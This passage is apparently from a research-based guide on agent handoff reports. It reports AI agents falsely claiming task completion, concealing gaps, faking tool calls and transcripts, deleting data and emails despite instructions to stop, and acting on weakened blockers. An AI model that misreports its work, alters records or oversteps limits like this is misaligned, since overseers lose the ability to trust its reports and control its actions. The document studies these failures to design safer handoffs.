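*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context, the text it can work from at once. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed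 a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap.

Agents that wrongly claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. These rates don't carry over to all work, because the researchers designed the tasks to be demanding after simpler ones had not reliably produced false claims. The tasks also involved only reading files, so the closest match in the billing task would be a claim such as "I checked the remaining 73 customers for special prices". Those checks leave no trace in the billing system, so the harness can verify the claim only if it logs read calls too.

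Subagents add another source of error. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, the agents covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose that they were incomplete. The paper also cites system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. A subagent's claim should therefore keep its own label when the main agent repeats it.

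*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with a false claim of success, such as a refund that the database didn't contain, compared with 3% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer could check the state independently, which may have reduced false claims, but Advani warns that a single domain with 15 such cases can't establish the cause. The 616 false successes were about 6% of all conversations, but the rates among failures are more relevant to a handoff because it follows a run that has already gone wrong.

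However, an agent that falsely claims to have finished the whole task will usually not trigger a handoff. The billing agent has reported that it stopped, so any false claims are more likely to be about individual steps, and neither study measured false claims of that kind.

Advani tested whether five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could catch an agent's false claims by reading the transcript. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple statistical classifier that flagged a tenth of the conversations caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Newer judges may do better, but they would still only be reading about the billing system, which the harness can query directly.

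In a separate set of runs with older models and everyday apps, false successes often came from agents that read a lot of data but changed nothing before claiming to be done. A harness can check for this by searching the action record for a call that could have made the claimed change.

Systems can differ a good deal in how often they falsely claim success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models controlled robots by writing code and then judged their own success. OpenAI's Astra falsely claimed success on 15.0% of its failed attempts, while two set-ups with Anthropic's Opus did so on 34.2% and 26.8%. Each system had only 20 to 41 failed attempts. In many of the failed attempts without a false claim, the run ended before the agent claimed anything, and a harness should not count these as admissions of failure.

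Agents can also under-report what they have done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found this in agents that navigate simulated environments. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it failed to close the task with a report, and mostly kept moving around instead.

### Mistaken belief or deliberate misstatement

A false statement doesn't reveal why the agent made it. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without reference to intent. The agent already had the contradicting evidence in its context, so missing information can't explain those claims, but it could have failed to use that evidence. *Done, But Not Sure* also found that some agents reported success without having made any progress. Their behaviour alone could not show whether they had misjudged the situation or were using the report as a default way to end the task.

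Mistaken belief better explains the Gemini CLI loss, because the agent's later commands would make sense only if the folder existed. It also fits the Codex deletions, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake", although he spoke for the company that makes the model.

The Replit case is less clear. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, says in its account of the incident that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, so it may plausibly have claimed that recovery was impossible out of ignorance. The same account alleges that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, and Fortune reports that Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" doesn't help determine the cause, because it is text that a model produced when asked to explain itself.

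Training may produce false claims that fit neither description well. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed earlier false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. A model trained this way could learn to report success without planning to mislead any particular person. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

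The strongest evidence that agents deliberately falsify records comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to inspect those transcripts. The setting was unusual, but the case shows why the record of an agent's actions should be kept where the agent cannot alter it.

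The receiver has to verify the same facts whatever the reason the agent's account is wrong. The reason matters more for deciding what to do with the agent afterwards. If the agent lacked a piece of information, someone can give it the query result and ask for a corrected account. If there are signs of tampering, someone should copy the record before doing anything else, and the agent should have no part in the checking.

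### Merging a log with a worker's report

Bishop and colleagues tested whether software can merge a system log with the outgoing worker's written report. Thirteen students played a game loosely based on a hospital ward. Each had ten minutes to fetch items and carry messages for five patients, with a two-minute memory task in the middle. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who knew nothing about the game. Every player left at least one task unfinished for each patient. The game logged movements, pickups and deliveries, but not the dialogue in which patients explained what they needed.

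The software turned the log and the written report into typed facts, such as a person's location or an unmet need. A fixed program converted the log. For the written report, a language model first rewrote the text into standard sentences, which a program then converted. The software matched the two sets and marked each fact as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or conflicting, and it kept both versions of conflicting facts. It also removed facts that later events had made outdated, so a patient who had received medicine no longer appeared as needing it. A language model wrote the final report from the remaining facts.

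To score a report, Bishop and colleagues estimated how much searching it would save a successor, counting both the rooms to visit and the conversations to hold. They separately estimated the effort that false statements would waste. The median results were:

| Basis of the report | Search cost saved | Cost of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Log and worker's report, merged | 548.64 | 45.67 |
| Worker's report alone | 158.87 | 135.67 |
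| Log alone | Significantly less than merged | 0 |
| Direct language-model summary of both | No significant difference from merged | 180.0 |

The merged report saved more than three times as much effort as the worker's own report and contained less misinformation. Compared with the log alone, it saved more effort but brought in errors from the worker that the log could not disprove. Which is better depends on how costly the errors are. The researchers also calculated a combined cost:

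combined cost = effort still needed + 3 × misinformation

The log alone did better than the merged report on this measure, with a median of 274.70 against 370.21 (lower is better). Bishop and colleagues chose the factor of 3 by hand and use the index only descriptively. In the billing task, an error that leads to a second payment could easily warrant a higher factor than one that wastes five minutes of somebody's time.

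The merged version's advantage over a direct summary also depended on the model. The main experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. With the newer GPT-5.6-terra, the direct summary had a median combined cost of 203.20, slightly better than the merged version's 233.20, and contained no more misinformation. The paper's discussion, however, describes this comparison as untested. For a company with access to current models, the main reason to use the merged representation is therefore that people can inspect it. They can look up where a fact came from and which facts conflict, while a direct summary may have resolved a conflict without showing that it existed.

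In the experiment, those conflicts were visible only in the software's internal representation. The final reports did not label sources or list disagreements, so a reader could not have told a confirmed location from a misremembered one. A handoff report should include the source labels in the text the receiver reads.

The study's setup differs considerably from a real handoff. The outgoing workers were human, and Bishop and colleagues didn't observe any receiver resuming the task, so they estimated the savings from a model of the game. The log was always correct, which a company can't assume of its own systems. The researchers also point out that leaving dialogue out of the log may have made the human reports look more useful than they would be in a workplace that records more.

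### What the agent's account can add

The same study gives companies a reason to keep the agent's account even if a log and fresh queries are more reliable. On average, 35% of the clauses in the workers' reports contained strategic knowledge, such as priorities, warnings and dead ends, though the share ranged from none to 66%. One player advised working on one patient at a time, and another noted that most patients wanted a message delivered and an answer brought back. No log contained this advice. The scoring gave it no credit, and Bishop and colleagues did not test whether it would help a successor.

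The objection is stronger for an AI agent than for a person. Much of a model's reasoning exists as text that the harness may have stored, so a receiver could in principle read it. But few people taking over 187 changes would have time to read it all, and the reasoning can be wrong too. The model with the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service data often used its reasoning to justify a claim of completion instead of checking it. A short account written when the agent stops is useful because it highlights what the receiver might need, as long as nobody treats it as proof.

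The receiver should first ask what the agent intended. The action record shows that the agent paused the renewal job, but the receiver can learn only from the agent's account that it meant to restart the job after the last customer. The model may have produced that reason afterwards, so an explanation that the harness stored with the original call is better evidence of intent than one written after the stop.

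Listing the options the agent rejected can save the receiver from repeating work. Suppose the agent decided against moving customers in batches because it concluded that the batch tool drops special prices. If it tried the tool, the record will contain the call and its result, and the label can point to that entry. If it only reasoned about the tool, someone needs to check the claim before anyone relies on it.

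Suspicions are worth including even when they turn out to be wrong. The agent might write that the billing system seemed to slow down for customers with old contracts, and that customer 47 has one. The harness can use the action record to compare response times for old and new contracts, and put the result next to the suspicion. If the harness can't test the suspicion, it could label it "agent's account, 16:10, suspicion, not checked".

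Bishop and colleagues recommend keeping such contributions verbatim and separate from the verified state. Exact wording matters because a summary can easily turn "the credit may have gone through" into "the credit went through". If a fresh check contradicts a statement in the account, the statement should stay, marked as contradicted, with the result beside it. Otherwise, the receiver may find the claim in the transcript or in a message to a colleague without knowing that somebody has already disproved it.

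## Stating what is still owed and what is still forbidden

Once the receiver knows which effects are confirmed, most of the remaining work follows by subtraction. In the billing task, this leaves the 293 steps not yet begun, which are customer 47's email and all four steps for customers 48 to 120. The agent's own changes add further duties that no subtraction can reveal, such as restarting the renewal job:

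open obligations = (requested steps − confirmed steps − unknown outcomes) + duties created by the agent's changes

Customer 47's credit stays out of the list until a query settles whether it exists.

Deng and colleagues automate the subtraction of completed work from requested work. For structured requests, their software matches the request against descriptions of the available tools and removes every effect that has a trusted receipt. For conversations, a language model first splits the request into separate obligations. The software then freezes that list before the next model proposes any action, so an obligation stays on the list even if that model omits it. For a handoff report, the harness or a person can similarly derive the list of remaining work from the request and the action record before comparing it with the agent's own list.

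In an audit, the derivation missed six of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required, all of them updates that the request implied without naming what had to change. Later checks stopped four of these misses from causing harm, but the other two led to false claims of completion. In the billing task, moving a customer might require a change to the contract database that nobody wrote down, so a person who knows the business should read the derived list once.

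The harness can search for temporary changes that are still open, which will find most of the duties the agent created. Other duties come from the content of actions that look finished. If the 46 emails told customers they could switch back within 14 days, the company has made 46 promises, and the action record shows only that the emails went out. The emails probably share a template, so reading one may be enough to find the promise.

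### Six fields for each obligation

A line such as "restart the renewal job" is easy to postpone and hard to check. Three of the obligations in the billing task could look like this in full (some details are invented):

| Field | Renewal job | Customer 47's email | The 68 customers free to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Restart the nightly job | Confirm the new plan | Carry out all four steps for each |
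| To whom | Every customer with a renewal due tonight | Customer 47 | The manager who requested the migration |
| Deadline | Midnight | None stated; send after the credit is settled | None stated; ask the manager |
| Consequence of missing it | Tonight's renewals do not run | The customer finds a new plan without any notice | The customers stay on the old plan |
| Owner | A named person with access to the scheduler | The receiver | The receiver |
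| Evidence of discharge | The scheduler lists the job as active, and tonight's run appears in its history | The mail server has a record of one sent email | The billing system has one new subscription, one cancellation and one credit each, and the mail server has one email each |

"None stated" is better than an empty cell, which could also mean that nobody looked for a deadline. The consequence helps the receiver decide what to do first. Failed renewals tonight would be much worse than an email to customer 47 tomorrow, even though the migration takes up most of the list.

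The evidence field should name something the receiver can look up after doing the work. Deng and colleagues accept only live evidence, and they distinguish obligations that are events from those that are conditions. An event, such as sending an email, only has to happen once. A condition, such as an active renewal job, has to remain true, and a colleague could pause the job again at 22:00. The receiver can therefore tick off the email once it is sent but should check the job again shortly before midnight.

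One obligation can also affect another. If the job runs before customer 47's credit is settled, it may charge the customer full price. The agent should note in the job's entry whether to settle the credit first or leave customer 47 out of tonight's run.

### Prohibitions can disappear during the run

Nobody can tell from the completed steps alone what an agent was forbidden to do, and the prohibition may exist only in a sentence that a user typed hours earlier. When a long run no longer fits into the model's context, many harnesses replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until she told it to. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she writes that her large inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost this instruction. The AI Incident Database's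 *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on her account, adds that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated orders to stop, and that she had to terminate it on the computer where it was running.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation 100 times with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but did not approve any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

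Estimates of how often constraints survive summarising vary widely. Across the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, 17% of the constraints they had inserted into long histories survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of 269 constraints survived the next compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The second figure is probably closer to ordinary use, because the first comes mostly from smaller models and from constraints placed at the start of the histories. The researchers had also often stitched those histories together from unrelated conversations.

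The 81% average covers large differences between kinds of instruction. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, compared with 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, which doesn't include prohibitions. An agent can also work out what it was building from its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the five accounts" may not be written anywhere else. Asking for constraints to be included may not be enough. In separate tests on programming tasks, the summarising prompt explicitly did so, but the first summary still left out about one of the task's three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two.

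The harness should therefore copy each prohibition into a separate list as soon as somebody states it, and attach the list to every summary. When Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract and reattach the constraints, more than 90% survived. The same list can go into the handoff report, because the receiver will need it as much as the agent did.

### When a blocker stays visible but stops blocking

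Keeping an instruction's wording does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the lost instruction directly after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls it constraint drift when a constraint weakens over a run, sometimes while still appearing in the prompt or summary.

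Sun and colleagues studied how this happens in a handoff by running 1,296 episodes on six model configurations, with invented office tasks such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document. In each episode, a reviewer with all the information identified the blocker, a generator wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action from a fixed set. The executor saw the handoff and the goal but not the full policy or the approval status. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, and the permissions never changed, so any later loss arose in the handoff or in how the executor used it.

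In one example, the goal is to send a redacted summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that somebody can complete afterwards. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

Sun and colleagues varied how the generator passed on the blocker. They counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff omitted it, turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or lost the details needed to act on it. These are the results for seven of the conditions:

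| What the handoff did | Episodes | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the blocker unchanged | 336 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Condensed the blocker through several summaries | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted the blocker into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
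| Cited a similar case or an exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Condensed the blocker but kept a fixed structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Deferring ownership led to the most forbidden actions, although repeated summarising damaged more handoffs. The wording may explain this. A summary that omits the blocker leaves the executor with less information, but the executor can read "the next agent will handle the approval" as permission to proceed. It is also natural for an agent to write this when it stops, since the approval will then be somebody else's job.

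### What each of the four fields does

Sun and colleagues then ran 64 damaged handoffs through two executors each and recorded forbidden actions in 85.2% of the 128 runs. After they repaired the handoffs by adding the stop status, the unresolved prerequisite, the responsible authority and a permissible fallback, the rate fell to 0.0%. The share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

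In a separate comparison, they generated new handoffs and restored either a single field or all four, with 64 episodes for each version:

| Field restored | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite alone | 73.4% |
| Authority alone | 21.9% |
| Fallback alone | 10.9% |
| Stop status alone | 0.0% |
| All four | 0.0% |

Naming the missing approval barely helped, while an explicit stop prevented every forbidden action. Mentioning finance in a report is therefore not enough to deal with the five customers. When handoffs had a stop label without the other fields, only 53.1% still contained the prerequisite, which means many receivers would have known that they must not act, but not what they were waiting for. The other three fields allow somebody to resolve the blocker.

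Instructions to the executor can also prevent forbidden actions. When Sun and colleagues left the 64 damaged handoffs unchanged but told the executor to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were still damaged, so the next reader without that instruction would face the same risk. A company that judges its reports only by whether anything went wrong could miss the damage for a long time.

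### How far the results apply to people

The experiment was more favourable to the stop label than most real handoffs would be. The executor had instructions to choose a safe fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker, and to treat caveats as non-blocking. If a handoff had turned a requirement into a caveat, an executor that ignored it was following those instructions. A person has no such rule and might phone finance on reading the word "approval". Adding the fallback also changed the action that the handoff recommended, so the handoff improved in more than its wording.

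The share of weakened blockers doesn't depend on those instructions, but it doesn't predict how often ordinary reports would weaken a blocker, because the researchers designed most of the conditions to put pressure on the blocker. The 76.7% covers only handoffs that deferred ownership and doesn't measure how often agents defer it unprompted. The tasks were synthetic, the actions were only labels, and no real system changed.

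Results also differed greatly between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DS-V4-Pro with reasoning on did so in 58.3% of episodes. Five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing how the researchers had produced or scored them. They mostly agreed on which blockers had lost their force, but agreed much less with the study's scoring of whether a handoff still named the responsible authority, so the figures for that field are the least certain.

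This study did not test whether people respond in the same way. Two accident investigations show that people can also lose track of how serious a warning is, though neither is a controlled comparison.

On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 052 ran short of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The crew had told one controller that they needed "priority" and could hold for about five minutes. A second controller told the next facility about the five minutes but not about the fuel. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a preliminary letter from the US accident investigators, controllers apparently did not perceive the urgency because the crew used non-standard wording. The phrase "minimum fuel" would have obliged each controller to inform the next one, and declaring an emergency was the way to get priority. The investigators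 later found that the first officer had wrongly assumed the controllers understood his request as an emergency, according to a document from the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022). As in the result for the prerequisite alone, the messages described the problem but lacked the standard label that would have triggered action.

In July 1985, after damage to a seal in a booster rocket joint, NASA placed a launch constraint, a formal blocker, on subsequent space shuttle flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, had imposed the constraint and regularly waived it. It was waived six times in a row before Challenger's last flight in January 1986, and the senior officials who reviewed that flight's readiness didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that the review record contained the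 concern, but the Commission found no mention of it in the reviews for that flight. Even a clearly stated blocker can fail if the responsible authority can waive it without the next decision-maker finding out. The handoff report should therefore list each waiver next to the blocker, with the reason and the name of the person who granted it.

### The finance approval, written twice

An agent that wants to sound helpful might describe the billing task's main blocker like this:

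> Customers 48 to 120 still need to be moved. A few of these accounts still need finance approval, which should be confirmed during the process.

Every statement in it is true, but the receiver learns first that 73 customers are waiting and then that approval is something to confirm along the way. "A few" doesn't identify the accounts, and "should be confirmed" doesn't assign the job to anyone. Someone who wants to finish before midnight could reasonably move all 73 and write to finance afterwards. If finance then refuses, the company has to reverse five migrations and send five corrections.

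With all four fields, the same blocker could read as follows (the account numbers and roles are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not move customers 52, 61, 77, 90 and 104. This covers all four steps, including the email. |
| Unresolved prerequisite | Finance has not approved the new plan for these five accounts. Approval for any other account does not count. |
| Responsible authority | The finance controller or her deputy. Support staff cannot approve it. |
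| Permissible fallback | Leave the five on the old plan, send the controller the request, and continue with the other 68 if the migration resumes. |

Each of these statements also needs its provenance label and time, for example a fresh check of the approval system at 17:32. The sentence about other accounts is based on two examples from Sun and colleagues. In one, a handoff carried a non-transferable approval over from one ticket to a copy of it. In the other, an expired exception with a different scope was treated as a reason to go ahead. A receiver who finds last month's approval for a similar customer could make the same mistake.

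The five customers also belong in the list of obligations, with a reference to the blocker. Otherwise everyone may correctly leave them alone and then forget that the company still has to move them.

The same format works for customer 47's credit, even though no permission is missing. The stop status is "do not issue this credit again", and the prerequisite is reliable confirmation of whether the first request took effect. The authority is whoever can confirm that in the billing system, and the fallback is to hold the email and query again later. Without this entry, a receiver who sees 46 credits and 47 cancellations might issue the credit that appears to be missing.

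A blocker also has to end when its condition no longer holds, because people learn to ignore prohibitions when a report is full of outdated ones. Sun and colleagues recommend recording a change to an earlier judgment and the reason for it. If the controller approves three of the five accounts at 18:10, the receiver can list those three migrations as ordinary obligations, with her message as evidence, and keep the blocker for the other two.

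## Writing the report so that a person can act on it

By 17:35 in the billing example, the harness has the action record, the results of its queries, and lists of what is still owed and forbidden. The receiver can't use all of this at once, so somebody has to choose a format. A raw trace lists everything the agent did and every reply it received, in order. In a free summary, a model describes the run in prose, with no fixed list of what to include. A structured report has fixed parts, and software can fill many of them directly from the record.

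### Four ways to hand over unfinished code

KC and Budathoki compared these formats with models as the receivers. They used 75 tasks, each rated at 15 minutes to four hours of work, from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that check each repair. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B began each task, and the researchers saved its work at up to three points: after its first change to the source code, after the next test or build result, and after its first change in response to a failure. All 75 tasks reached the first two points but only 31 reached the third, which made 181 interruptions in total.

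After each interruption, a successor model continued the original task with either the same files alone or those files plus a raw trace, a free-form summary or structured notes. Three successors (Qwen again, Gemma and Devstral) worked from all four versions, for a total of 2,172 runs. In the table, an event is one action by the successor or one result it received, and event counts are medians.

| Handoff | Qwen: events | Qwen: solved | Gemma: events | Gemma: solved | Devstral: events | Devstral: solved |
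|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 99 | 46.4% | 49 | 42.5% | 175 | 34.3% |
| Raw trace | 41 | 52.5% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 | 49.2% |
| Free summary | 53 | 51.4% | 33 | 44.2% | 123 | 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 | 50.8% | 39 | 43.6% | 125 | 44.8% |

Compared with the files alone, raw traces cut the number of events by 57–59%, and the two kinds of notes cut it by 20–46%. All three formats also cut the total text the successor processed by 42–63%, because a longer first prompt made many later turns unnecessary. When Gemma and Devstral began the tasks instead of Qwen, raw traces still reduced the number of events for every successor.

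The effect on the number of solved tasks was smaller and less consistent. Raw traces increased the share of tasks solved by every successor, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. Notes increased Devstral's share by about 10 points, but the gains of 1.1 to 5.0 points for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

Some of the summary's benefit came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 cases, the code was already correct at the interruption. Devstral ended with a failing version in 14 of those cases when given only the files, but in only one when given a free summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with the summary. A person who takes over the billing task could make a similar mistake if nobody tells them that customers 1 to 46 are done.

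Handoffs were especially useful to Devstral after a failed test, since the files alone don't record the failure. Devstral solved 6 of these 31 tasks with the files alone, 12 with either a raw trace or a free summary, and 11 with structured notes. Qwen solved 11 with the files alone, 15 with a trace, and 14 with either a summary or structured notes. Only the trace helped Gemma, which solved 12 with the files alone, 14 with a trace, 10 with a summary, and 12 with structured notes.

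Structured notes did no better overall than free summaries, which weakens the case for a fixed form. In one task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed, while successors given a raw trace or a summary solved the task. In another, only the successor given structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the fault, the relevant test and the doubts about the partial repair. A fixed form therefore needs some space for free text. It helps a person mainly because they know where to look for each kind of fact and because software can fill in and check the parts.

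### Why the ranking may not carry over to people

Raw traces did best in the experiment partly because a model can read a long prompt quickly. The median first prompt had 7,200 characters with the files alone, 87,000 with a raw trace and 10,000 with structured notes. The trace therefore added about 80,000 characters and the structured notes about 2,800. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Rounding that to 240, and allowing six characters a word including the space, gives:

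79,800 ÷ (6 × 240) ≈ 55 minutes for the raw trace

2,800 ÷ (6 × 240) ≈ 2 minutes for the structured notes

These times are calculated, not measured. Reading a trace would probably take longer, because logs are full of file paths, identifiers and error codes, which people read more slowly than prose. The longest first prompt with a trace, at 471,000 characters, would take more than five hours.

Few people would read a trace from start to finish. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described overseeing agents through spot-checking and heuristic judgment rather than full review. A receiver who spot-checks 187 successful changes could easily miss the one that paused the renewal job.

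*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies in which people checked the work of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants had a list of the agent's steps with summaries in between. One task was to compare ticket prices at an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

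The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong or lacked support, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with prose that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is only rough. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. This is a good reason to organise a handoff report around the state of the billing system instead of the steps the agent took.

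The third study tested a checklist with links into the full trace. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 with the ordinary display. But overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, a difference the researchers don't consider meaningful. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. The billing report should therefore avoid green ticks and record what somebody checked and when.

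A trace is still useful for looking things up, especially with a good display. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about an agent's output files 74 seconds faster with a new interface than with an existing dashboard. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that a visual trace helped people find errors more effectively than a coding agent's terminal log. Participants did not have to take over the agent's work in either study.

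The files-only option may also be worse for a person than it was for the models. A successor on a coding task can rerun a test to see what happens, but a receiver who reruns a billing step may issue a second credit.

### An order for the parts

The most urgent facts should come first, because the receiver may get a phone call halfway through the report or start work after reading only the first screen. None of these experiments varied the order of a report's parts, so the order below is based on reasoning about the billing task.

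| Part | Reason for its place | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and dangers | The receiver may have little time, and some harm is irreversible | Harness |
| Blockers | Somebody who sees the list of work first may start on a forbidden step | Harness |
| Unknown outcomes | They look like unfinished work, so a receiver may repeat them | Harness |
| Current state | The receiver needs it to choose between resuming and unwinding | Harness, from fresh queries |
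| Completed effects, by group | They show what not to repeat, and what there is to unwind | Harness |
| Obligations | By now the receiver knows which steps are forbidden or already done | Harness, with a check by someone who knows the business |
| The agent's suggestions | The receiver has already seen the facts that might contradict them | Model |
| Links to the full record | Only some receivers need the details | Harness |

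The report should open with a line or two identifying the task, the time of the report, and when and why the agent stopped. Hospitals that use I-PASS, a scheme for handing over patients, also put urgency first by starting with how ill the patient is.

Restarting the renewal job is both a deadline and an obligation, but the report should list it only once, at the top. If it were listed twice, somebody might update one entry and forget the other. The blocker's four fields belong in one place for a similar reason.

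The report should group completed effects that the receiver would treat alike. Customers 1 to 46 went through the same four steps, so they can share a line, while customer 47 needs a separate one. A chronological list would take 186 lines and make the difference between customers 46 and 47 hard to spot.

A part with nothing to report should still contain an entry, such as "no blockers recorded". AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends giving the format a version number so that receivers can reject malformed handoffs. Rejection works between programs, but a person needs even an incomplete report when the renewal job is due at midnight, so the harness should send it with the gaps marked.

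### What the harness fills in and what the model writes

In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, code filled in some fields and a model filled in the others, including the work completed, the remaining uncertainty, advice on rolling back and a recommended next action. In a report to a person, the harness should also fill in the work completed, because a false entry there can lead to a duplicate or missed payment.

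Agents' free-form reports leave out a lot. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how many questions about 37 coding tasks could be answered from the full execution record and from the agents' reports to the user. The share was 40.7 percentage points lower with the reports. These were routine progress reports, and an agent might include more if it knew that somebody was about to take over.

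Tickets that agents wrote to ask for help had a narrower gap. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, placed obstacles such as a read-only folder in front of coding agents and let them file a ticket to a person. A model then rated 3,149 of the tickets. Nearly all fully described the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming work, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress. The form had no separate field for completed or remaining work, which may explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues recommend explicitly asking for saved changes, unfinished work and verification status. They didn't measure whether people would rate the tickets the same way.

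The same study also tested a harness that checked for signs of an obstacle and offered the agent a ticket with the observed errors and attempted commands already filled in. With the ordinary harness, none of 510 runs by a small model produced a ticket that met a strict standard for timing, accuracy and completeness, but 108 did with the new one. The new harness also reminded the model to review its remaining work, so the filled-in fields may not explain all of the improvement.

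An agent asked for a report at the last moment may misstate whether it finished the task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), models more often reported an unfinished task as completed when researchers had withdrawn the models' tools. A model might have used "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, but the receiver would still get a false status. A harness that withdraws the billing agent's tools and allows it one final turn should therefore use that turn to ask for reasons and suspicions, and take the completion status from the record.

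The model's part of the report can still be useful for explaining why the agent stopped, which options it rejected and what it would do next. The harness should compare any suggestion with the list of blockers before sending the report. The handoffs that Sun and colleagues tested included a recommended action alongside the text and status fields, and a reader in a hurry might follow such a recommendation without reading the rest. If the agent suggests continuing with customer 52, the harness can add "forbidden, see blockers" to that line.

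Both the harness and the model should report only what a check established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have described the test and its stand-in. The paper also recommends listing pending checks separately from established outcomes.

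### What other proposals include

Jiexi Xu's 2025 paper on agentic metacognition, in which a second agent watches the first, is one of several proposals for what a person should receive. Xu would give them a summary of the agent's "thought process", the task's state at the failure, and the full conversation log. Xu doesn't say what the state should contain, so a developer could follow the proposal and leave out the paused job. Including the full log also brings back the problem of how much the person has to read. Xu calls for user studies as future work, and so far nobody has shown that the summary helps the person who receives it.

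*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol through which agents contact people by email or chat. Each request contains a reason, the context and the input required. The person sees a one-line summary, a longer text and a set of options, which a chat program can show as buttons. This format suits a single decision, such as approving a restart. A "Retry" button for customer 47's credit would be dangerous, because somebody could press it before anyone had queried the billing system. The paper demonstrates the protocol only in a simulated software incident.

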